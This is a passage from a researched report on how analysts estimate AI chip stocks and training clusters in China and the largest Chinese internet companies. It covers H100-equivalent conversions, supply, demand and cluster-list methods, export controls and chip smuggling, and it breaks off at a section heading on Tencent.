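# Who holds the largest AI training clusters in Asia: how chip stocks are estimated, distributed and limited by export controls

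## What a training cluster is and how chips are counted

A training cluster is a group of AI chips joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one AI model at the same time. The number of chips a company can bring together roughly limits the size of the model it can train. The largest known clusters are in the United States. Outside the United States, the largest known stocks of chips belong mostly to Chinese companies, including the internet groups Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and the equipment maker Huawei. Very few of these companies publish how many chips they have, so outsiders estimate their stocks from chip sales, company accounts, press reports and satellite images. This report counts the Gulf states as part of Asia but lists them separately because US companies are partners in the large projects there.

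### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models require. A modern model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and running it means repeatedly multiplying those weights by other numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip does many thousands of these multiplications at once. Nvidia and AMD call their AI chips GPUs, after the graphics processors they grew out of, while other makers call theirs accelerators. The two main parts of each chip are logic, which does the arithmetic, and memory, which holds the weights and feeds them to the logic. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies.

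Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, notes that "chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or the finished package. Each Nvidia Blackwell GPU package holds two large logic dies. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China, he was counting dies, so Epoch AI halved the figure to 3 million. The chip counts below refer to packages.

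During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of examples, calculate how each of the model's weights should change to reduce its errors, and apply the changes. Developers split both the batch and the model across many chips, which must combine their results before the next cycle can begin. The most advanced models need tens of thousands of chips, and at that scale, according to Epoch AI, the chips' logic is idle part of the time while it waits for data. Links between chips are much slower than the memory inside them. In a group of eight Nvidia B200s, memory moves a total of 64 terabytes per second (TB/s), while the links between chips move only 14.4 TB/s, according to *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. Manufacturers therefore build closely connected groups of chips, with 72 in one rack in Nvidia's main system and 384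 across 16 racks in Huawei's CloudMatrix, and a cluster links many of these groups.

Answering users' requests, called inference, is easier to spread across sites than training. One copy of a model needs anything from a single chip to a few racks, and each user's request can be processed independently. A company can therefore serve the public from a dozen buildings in different cities, even if none of them could train a leading model alone.

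### A cluster is smaller than a stock

A company's chip stock is all the chips it has, across all sites and uses. Much of that stock is never used for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development. Even the research half is more than any one training run uses, because most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments.

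A large site is not necessarily a training cluster. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) defines a cluster as a large quantity of AI chips on one continuous campus, and only some of these campuses have the high-bandwidth network needed to make the chips work as a single machine. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), a Chinese technology news site, citing Bloomberg. This would be among the largest known groups of Huawei chips, but DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

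### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in strength that adding them up one by one tells little. The usual remedy is to convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia GPU that dominated the market in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI defines it this way:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

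"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number in eight binary digits, a low-precision format that works well for AI. The peak is the "dense" rate, which excludes the speedup from skipping zeros that chipmakers often advertise. For an H100, it is about 1,980 trillion operations per second.

The H20 is a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. US export rules rate chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The H20's rating is 2,368, according to a figure from the brokerage Bernstein that Epoch AI quotes. Dividing by 8 gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 0.15 of the H100's 1,980 trillion.

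Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rate for Huawei's Ascend 910C, so it assumed double the 16-bit rate. That gives 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second, or 0.76 to 0.81 of an H100. Its estimate for 2025 counts 600,000 of the chips as 460,000 H100e, or 0.77 each. Cottier and Bye (2026) use 0.76 in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

In *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers. The 8-bit rate is half that, 4,500 trillion, which makes a B200 equivalent to 2.3 H100s. But Nvidia sells most B200s inside its GB200 systems, where each GPU is rated 10% higher, or about 2.5 H100s.

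A hundred thousand chips can amount to 15,000 or 250,000 H100e depending on the chip model, so a news report that gives only the number of chips is nearly useless for estimating computing power.

| Chip | Maker | First sold | H100e per chip | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 | 0.32 | Leading chip until 2022 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 2022 | 0.32 | A100 for China, slower links |
| H100 | Nvidia | 2022 | 1 | The yardstick |
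| H800 | Nvidia | 2022 | 1 | H100 for China, slower links |
| H20 | Nvidia | 2024 | 0.15 | For China, much weaker logic |
| H200 | Nvidia | 2024 | 1 | H100 with more memory |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2024 | 2.5 | Blackwell generation |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2025 | 2.5 | B200 with more memory |
| MI308X | AMD | 2023 | well below 1 | MI300X for China |
| MI325X | AMD | 2024 | 1.3 | MI300X with more memory |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 2023 | 0.35 (0.28–0.40) | Several versions |
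| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 2024 | 0.77 | Volume production in 2025 |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 2026 | 0.5 | Two versions, PR and DT |

Most of these values follow from Epoch AI's ratings. The MI325X figure comes from AMD's rating of about 2,600 trillion operations per second. The MI308X figure is only an upper bound. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that the H100's processing performance is almost ten times the export threshold, so a chip cut down to comply must be far slower than the H100. The four China versions exist only because of those export rules.

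### Where the unit misleads

The formula has no term for memory, so the table gives the H200 the same value as the H100, although the H200 has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB and reads it at 4.8 TB/s rather than 3.35 TB/s. Memory matters less for training, but for inference it can matter more than arithmetic speed, because a model writes its answer about a word at a time, and at each step the chip must read the weights from memory again to do only a few calculations with each one.

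H100-equivalent (H100e) counts leave out memory bandwidth, which understates the H20 most. Nvidia cut the H20's computing power but left it about 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than an H100 has. If a model fills 70 gigabytes and serves a single user, an H20 can read the whole model about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. The H20 therefore generates text slightly faster, even though it counts as only 0.15 of an H100. This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each reading of the weights then serves all of them and computing power becomes the limit again. Still, a Chinese company with a large stock of H20s can answer far more requests than its H100e total implies.

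H100e values also don't reflect the difference in memory bandwidth between two versions of Huawei's newest chip, the 950PR and the 950DT. Both use the same compute die and so have the same H100e value, but according to Epoch AI, the PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s and the DT's is 4 TB/s.

Measuring chips by their 8-bit performance also adds a bias. Blackwell chips can work in 4-bit format at double the speed, and the H100 cannot, so a developer who can use 4-bit numbers gets more than 2.5 times as much from a B200 as from an H100. To address these gaps, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, as Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6×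 in one year*, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

H100e may overstate the performance of Chinese chips, and the evidence on software is better than the evidence on networking. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips deliver less in practice than their H100e value because CANN, Huawei's programming software, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Tom's Hardware reported in *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* that DeepSeek put the 910C at 60% of an H100 for inference. That is about a fifth below the chip's H100e value, but the gap may differ for training.

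The sources disagree about networking. ChinaTalk imagines two countries with 2 million H100e each, one holding 1.55 million mostly strong chips and the other 7 million mostly weak ones. It argues that the second could not train leading models because its chips would spend too much time exchanging data. The example also spreads the second country's best chips across several sites, so the argument is partly about concentration. Epoch AI thinks linking chips may be where Huawei competes best. Huawei promises 2 TB/s of link bandwidth for each Ascend 950, which is 2.5 times the 910C's and roughly equal to a B200's. If Huawei delivers that, the 950 may not share the 910C's networking handicap, at least within one tightly connected group of chips.

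### Owned, rented and used

A developer's computing power can be counted by the chips it owns or the chips it uses. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than any other AI developer, and rented nearly all of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. It would rank first in a list of users but near the bottom of a list of owners, because it owns very little. Adding the two lists together would count the same chips twice.

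Google, by contrast, owns a vast stock of chips, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only part of it. The rest goes to cloud customers and to products such as search and advertising. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also run cloud businesses, so other companies may be using the chips they own. When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, Epoch AI's ownership figures count those chips in the owner's total.

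Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times. It reports the middle result with a 90% interval, the range it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For OpenAI, that interval ran from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI cautions that the ranking of two companies can be clear even when their intervals overlap. If both figures depend on the same uncertain total of Nvidia sales, a higher total raises both and can leave their order unchanged.

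### Announced, installed and running

Chips pass through several stages before they are in use, and reports often don't distinguish between them. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips are only planned, and the plan depends on how fast Huawei can make them. At 0.5 H100e each, they would come to 80,000 H100e, but they add nothing to what DeepSeek can run today. Chips that have been sold may not be running yet either. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and the chips can then take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start up. Cottier and Bye allow four months for Huawei's chips.

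Huawei's own campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, includes all the stages, so a headline could use any of several figures for it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists three AI buildings running by August 2026, with an estimated 81,000 H100e. A fourth was structurally complete but still needed its servers; Epoch AI expects it to start in late December and raise the total to 104,000. A fifth, under construction, would bring the total to 141,000 in early 2028. One report mentions as many as 50 buildings eventually, under an unconfirmed second phase.

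### Megawatts in place of chips

Nobody outside can count the chips in a closed building. Electricity is harder to hide. Companies announce the power of their sites in megawatts, and nearly all the power that goes into a chip comes out as heat, which a data centre must get rid of through cooling equipment that satellites can see. Epoch AI links power to chips with a simple product:

Power = chip's rated power × number of chips × server overhead × building overhead

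The server overhead, a factor of 1.82, covers the other processors, storage and network switches. The building overhead, a factor of about 1.14 for specialised AI sites in 2023, covers mainly cooling. Together they slightly more than double the chips' own power draw, so 100,000 H100s, rated at 700 watts each, need about 145 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye estimated the computing capacity at Horinger from its cooling equipment. They identified the type, size and number of cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and estimated that the computing equipment in the four finished buildings could draw up to 286 megawatts. They excluded another zone of nearly identical buildings because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Epoch AI also assumes that racks fill only about 76% of the available capacity, as local reports indicate, which leaves 170 megawatts for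 the three buildings in operation. Judging by Huawei's sales when each building opened, the chips inside are probably about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

The weakest step is usually guessing which chips a cluster contains, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that each megawatt of OpenAI's disclosed power supported roughly 500 H100e at the end of 2023, when the total was about 0.2 gigawatts, and 900 at the end of 2025, when it was 1.9 gigawatts. Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt of computing equipment, before counting the power for cooling.

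## How much computing power China has in total

Estimates of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 range from about 1.1 million to about 2.8 million H100e, and the true figure could be higher. Much of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. The low figure covers chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels and chips that Huawei made. The high figure adds smuggled chips, the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers, and chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. Researchers have tried three methods: adding up the chips that reached Chinese users, working back from the AI services those users run, and listing publicly known clusters.

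### Counting the supply

For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips from four sources.

| Where the chips come from | H100e, central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
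| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million H100e of this computing power is physically in China. The other million is in data centres elsewhere, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies use it over the internet. The figures for smuggling and remote access come from simulations built on press reports, court cases and tender documents, and are by far the least certain.

The lower and upper ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four estimates' lower and upper ends. A range that wide would be right only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and a rough calculation narrows the range to 2.2 to 4.0 million.

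Nvidia's H20 makes up about 1.5 million of the roughly 2 million legally imported chips but provides slightly less than half of their computing power, because each H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e. The 116,000 H800s provide a quarter of the computing power, though they are only 6% of the chips. ChinaTalk's conversion for AMD's MI308X looks wrong. It counts 32,500 of these chips as 21,500 H100e, or 0.66 each, which would put the MI308X several times over the export limit that AMD designed it to meet. At the H20's rate they would come to about 5,000 H100e, so correcting the figure would hardly change the total.

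Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e made in China. Nine smaller chip designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, account for the rest. Zakaria left out the smallest makers, which publish no specifications, as well as orders for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X that were still waiting for approval. He also did not subtract chips that have burned out.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but it does not regularly report how many chips it sold. Epoch AI, whose data ChinaTalk uses for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, divides this revenue among the chip models with the help of remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price:

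Chips sold = revenue from that model ÷ average price per chip

Dividing Nvidia's H20 revenue by the chip's price gives an estimate of about 1.49 million chips sold. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $13.3 billion from H20s, about 13% of its $102.3 billion in computing hardware revenue. Press reports put the price at $12,000 to $15,000 early in 2024 and at $12,000 by July. Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 with a midpoint of about $12,200, which gives 1.09 million chips. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth in the spring of 2025, before US restrictions stopped sales, or about 400,000 chips at roughly $11,400 each. ChinaTalk's figure for the total is 1,495,352.

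The method is far too imprecise to justify those seven digits. The total would be 1.2 million at the top of Epoch AI's price range and 1.8 million at the bottom. Analysts quoted by Reuters separately estimated that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, which supports the middle of the range.

AMD's sales are easier to estimate because the company disclosed that it sold $390 million worth of MI308Xs to China in 2025. At $12,000 each, that is 32,500 chips. Estimates for older Nvidia chips are less certain. As far as Epoch AI knows, Nvidia has never published its revenue from the A800 or H800, so Epoch AI infers sales of both from Nvidia's total revenue in China while they were on sale. For the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of the chips before the first export controls in 2022.

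The one good test of the method concerns sales outside China. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's revenue model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively. An error of 15% either way is therefore plausible even for chips with well-documented prices.

Huawei does not publish sales of its AI chips, so Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025. Some smaller Chinese companies disclose more. Cambricon, a chip designer listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 units of all its products in 2025.

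### Counting the demand

The day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published a second article, by Nick Corvino, estimating how many chips China's AI services would need. Zakaria and Corvino did not compare results until both articles were finished.

Corvino first estimated the computing needed for inference in chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses, and arrived at 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He used American data to derive the largest part, 50,000 H100e for companies that build AI models into their own software. OpenAI has disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a year, and that about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, those customers alone need about 41,000 H100e. Corvino added estimates for OpenAI's American competitors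 and assumed that Chinese demand is 40% of the American total.

Other parts of the estimate are little more than guesses. Corvino is least confident in the 45,000 H100e he allows for government surveillance, military and industrial uses. His figure for casual users also looks low. He estimates that 300 million people using about 1,000 tokens a day need 1,000 H100e in total, but at the rate he applies to business customers they would need more than 15,000. The lower figure could be right only if models that use very little computing power answer most of their questions.

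For training, Corvino took the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised it by half, because he thinks Chinese developers understate how much computing they use. He then estimated how many training runs China's large, medium-sized and state-backed developers carry out each year, and added an allowance for research. The total came to 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

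He then turned the chips at work into a national stock in three steps:

- 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000, because installed inference chips are busy about 55% of the time
- 431,000 + 128,000 for training ≈ 558,000
- 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million, because he assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment

The 20% comes from conversations and from what Corvino describes as the common range in the field, 10% to 30%. The result is 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Across that range, each percentage point changes the result by an average of 186,000 H100e, more than his entire estimate for training.

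The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 chips he divides by it already include idle ones. Averaged over the year, about 271,000 chips are busy, 237,000 with inference and 34,000 with training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives a stock of 1.4 million, half his result. A stock of 2.8 million would mean that just under 10% of China's chips were busy at any time, slightly below the bottom of his own range.

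The match between the two articles is therefore weak evidence. Corvino would have estimated 3.7 million if he had used 15% instead of 20%, and 2.2 million if he had used 25%, and his data give no reason to prefer any of these percentages. He acknowledges that he and Zakaria may both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Zakaria is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten.

Corvino's figure of 558,000 H100e is more useful as a minimum, since it doesn't depend on assumptions about chips in storage or in transit. But it is well below the 1.4 million H100e that China had from legal imports and its own chipmakers. The demand count alone is therefore no reason to think that China needed smuggled or rented chips, except perhaps for training, which requires the best hardware.

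The method is even less reliable for forecasting. Corvino calculates that a fivefold rise in the use of AI services during 2026, in line with recent growth worldwide, would imply a Chinese stock of 11 million H100e by the end of the year. His calculation holds chip utilization and model efficiency fixed, but companies short of chips would more likely run their existing ones harder or switch to more efficient models.

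### Listing the known clusters

A list of individual sites avoids assumptions about prices and utilisation, but it can include only what somebody has made public. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They ran automated Google searches for consecutive 12-day periods and used a language model to pick out clusters from more than 20,000 web pages. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. The list includes only systems that, when they started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system.

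In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power on the list and China about 15%, measured in 16-bit operations. Measured in H100e, the list contains 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union, which puts China's share below 11%. The number format matters because some older chips have no faster 8-bit mode, so a conversion based on the H100's 8-bit speed gives them less weight.

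Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. They checked this against chip production, companies' statements about their own stocks, and an estimate of China's total by the market research firm IDC. Coverage varies widely. They found 43% of the H100s that Meta said it had, but none of Apple's. They identified only about 2% of the weaker chips that Nvidia made for China, and no H20s, although for many Chinese systems they had a performance figure without a chip type.

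The country shares are reliable only if the search missed about the same proportion of capacity in every country. Pilz and colleagues think this is roughly true, because their coverage of China, measured against IDC's total, was also between 10% and 20% every year from 2020 to 2024. They are less sure about changes over time. China's share of their list rises to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then falls, but they cannot tell whether this really happened or whether they were missing too many systems. If they found between 10% and 20% of China's capacity, China had between 550,000 and 1.1 million H100e in March 2025.

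Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, withholds the names and other identifying details of the Chinese systems, and Pilz and colleagues do not publish how they found them. They explain that some Chinese websites removed information or began to serve malware after earlier public reports cited them. Owners also have reasons to keep their systems secret, especially if they use smuggled chips. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to US sanctions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the international ranking of supercomputers.

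The secrecy protects the sources, but it also prevents outsiders from checking individual Chinese entries. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

### Why one estimate is 5% and another an eighth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned "just over 5%" of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk says that China has access to about an eighth, though 2.8 million out of a world total of 20 million is 14%, or about a seventh. The two estimates differ almost entirely because of what they include.

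| Millions of H100e, end of 2025 | Epoch AI, early April 2026 | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought officially | about 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Huawei chips | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Other Chinese chips | left out | 0.20 |
| Smuggled chips | left out | 0.45 |
| Chips used remotely | left out | 1.03 |
| Total | about 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Share of 20 million | 5–6% | 14% |

ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei from Epoch AI, so the match between the two estimates is not independent confirmation. Both estimates would be too high if Huawei has unsold chips, because Epoch AI assumes that the company sold everything it made, all of it in China.

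The remaining difference of about a million is mainly because Epoch AI counts the chips that Chinese companies own, while ChinaTalk counts the chips they can use, including rented ones. Some of the rented chips belong to American companies, so China's 14% overlaps with the American share and the two can't be added together.

Smuggled chips, by contrast, are in China and belong to Chinese companies. Epoch AI first left them out because it had no estimate of its own. Its *Diversion and resale*, published at the end of April 2026, estimates them at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central figure raises Epoch AI's total for China to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. At the upper end of the interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of the computing power inside China.

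Epoch AI also found in April that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had made its world total about 5% too high. Correcting the error raises the original estimate of China's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on trade records instead of company revenue. It found that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. This method counts chips by location, so it leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad, but it may include some smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The 10% is close to the 9% in Epoch AI's sales-based count once smuggling is included, although the two may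 not cover exactly the same period.

### Official totals in exaflops

Chinese officials publish national totals in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's supply article links to a government speech that puts China's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the industry ministry wants to reach 9,800 exaflops by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years.

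Converting these totals into H100s requires knowing their number format, which neither source gives. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and twice as many 8-bit operations. If the official total of 1,590 exaflops is measured in 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If it is measured in 8-bit operations, it equals 800,000, which is below Epoch AI's lowest count. A total in 32-bit operations would imply far more chips than either.

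IDC specifies that its estimates are for 16-bit computing. Its figures, as quoted by Pilz and colleagues, show China's capacity growing from 75 exaflops in 2020 to 725 in 2024, which equals about 730,000 H100s. The official total for 2025 is more than double the 2024 figure, but the two sources may not cover the same things, so the difference does not show how much China added in a year.

It is also unclear which machines the official total covers. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, combine several sites in one figure, or count server racks instead of chips. A national total built from such reports could include old chips of little use for large models, or leave out smuggled chips that their owners don't want to declare.

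China's target for 2030 is modest by American standards. It equals 5 million H100s if measured in 8-bit operations, or 10 million if measured in 16-bit ones, and Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. To go from 1,590 to 9,800 exaflops in five years, China's capacity would have to grow about 44% a year. The world's AI computing capacity has more than tripled each year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

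### China and the largest American owners

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Together they had about 14 million H100e, 13 times Epoch AI's original count for all of China. The ratio falls to 8 if China's total includes Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, and to 5 if it includes everything in ChinaTalk's total. On Epoch AI's original count, China also had less than any one of the leading American companies. CoreWeave, a much smaller American cloud company, had about 850,000 H100e, more than three-quarters of China's total on that count.

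China's rank among these companies depends on what is counted. Google probably had more than China on all of these counts, since even the top of ChinaTalk's interval, 4.8 million H100e, is slightly less than Google's stock of about 5 million. But the other four companies averaged about 2.3 million each, so ChinaTalk's central total of 2.8 million would put China ahead of at least one of them. It is much more certain that China has less than the five companies combined. Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of that gap.

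The gap in computing power between the largest individual sites in China and the US is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

More recent work has mostly changed the estimates of how China gets its chips. In November, Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power; ChinaTalk's count puts their share at 52%. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reported for SemiAnalysis in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If that figure includes cooling and other equipment, it would power about a million H100s, or more H100e if many of the chips are Blackwells. That is well above Epoch AI's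 central estimate of 660,000 for smuggling up to the end of 2025, but within its interval.

The rest of the world has also been adding chips quickly. If world capacity grew in 2026 as fast as it has since 2022, China's stock would have had to more than triple that year to keep its share. In the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs, slightly more than ChinaTalk counted in all of China at the end of 2025.

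## What the largest Chinese internet companies hold

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu account for a large part of China's AI computing power. None of them publishes its chip stock, but their spending, chip purchases and data-centre space suggest that ByteDance very probably has the most and Baidu the least. Alibaba and Tencent are too close to rank with confidence.

The best-known purchase figures for individual companies come from the market research firm Omdia, which estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. If all of them were H20s, each company got the equivalent of about 35,000 H100s for roughly $2.8 billion, and together they bought more than 40% of the H20s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in the year to January 2025. Even a small share of stronger chips would raise the computing power considerably. The figures are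 a poor guide to what either company has bought since, because US restrictions stopped H20 sales in the spring of 2025.

### ByteDance

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, is a private company, so most figures for its spending come from unnamed people who talked to reporters. In May 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that the company had increased its budget for the year by at least a quarter as memory prices rose. By September it was discussing spending as much as $70 billion, according to *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026), a Chinese article that cites Bloomberg. That would be more than twice the 2025 total, so the 2025 total must have been below $35 billion. Spending could reach $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stay good.

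ByteDance has not confirmed these plans, but its finances are consistent with them. It sought to borrow $20 billion from banks and raised the amount to $29.6 billion because lenders wanted to lend more. The loan is for general corporate purposes, so it may not all go into data centres. ByteDance's net profit margin fell from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, mainly because of spending on AI, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), which cites the technology news site The Information.

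Much of this computing power serves products that millions of people use every day. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis article by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026). The company also trains language models and the video generator Seedance, and recommends videos on Douyin and TikTok. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, sells models and computing power to other companies, so some of the chips ByteDance owns are used for its customers' work.

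ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-centre space in China. In the usual arrangement, called wholesale colocation, the landlord provides the building, electricity and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers, including the chips. A company that rents this way can own a very large number of chips even if it owns hardly any data centres.

ByteDance is also changing its suppliers. Feng reported that it would spend a larger share of its budget on domestic chips, and Liu (2026) reported that it had bought tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a small Shanghai chip designer. ByteDance is developing its own AI chip too. Udinmwen (2026), in *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely*, reported in July that the company wanted the chip ready within months and that the American chip company Qualcomm was helping it secure manufacturing capacity.

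### Alibaba

Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business and publishes its capex every quarter because it is listed in New York and Hong Kong. Alibaba (2025) put its spending on AI and cloud infrastructure at about RMB120 billion ($17 billion) in the four quarters to September 2025. It spent almost as much in just two quarters of 2026, with RMB67.7 billion from April to June and RMB50.5 billion from July to September, a total of $17.5 billion.

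Not all of the increase went to AI chips. Alibaba (2026) attributed the rise in the June quarter partly to the timing of purchases and higher prices for many chip components. It also bought more CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, because it expects AI agents to need them. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) gives much the same reasons for the September quarter, along with a faster expansion of computing capacity. Spending fell by a quarter between the two periods, so multiplying one period's figure by four can give a badly wrong total for the year.

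Alibaba had promised to invest more than RMB380 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. In November 2026, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changes in government policy on computing power around the world might lead the company to lower both its long-term target for computing capacity and its total investment (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Wu still expects the heaviest spending to come in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

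Alibaba has the most established chip programme of the four apart from Baidu's. Its subsidiary T-Head designs AI chips called Zhenwu, as well as CPUs and networking chips. More than 650 outside customers use Zhenwu chips through Alibaba's cloud, and T-Head plans to start selling the next model, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba does not say how many Zhenwu chips it has installed. ChinaTalk's count of Chinese production implies an upper limit of about 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which is the combined total for T-Head and eight other small designers.

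Alibaba uses its computing power to train its Qwen models and to run the Qwen app, which answers questions and helps people shop. It also rents out a great deal of that power. In the September quarter, AI products brought in RMB17.9 billion, or 29% of its cloud division's revenue. The buyers include AI developers training their own models, as well as carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies. Alibaba owns some of its data centres and leases others.

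### Tencent

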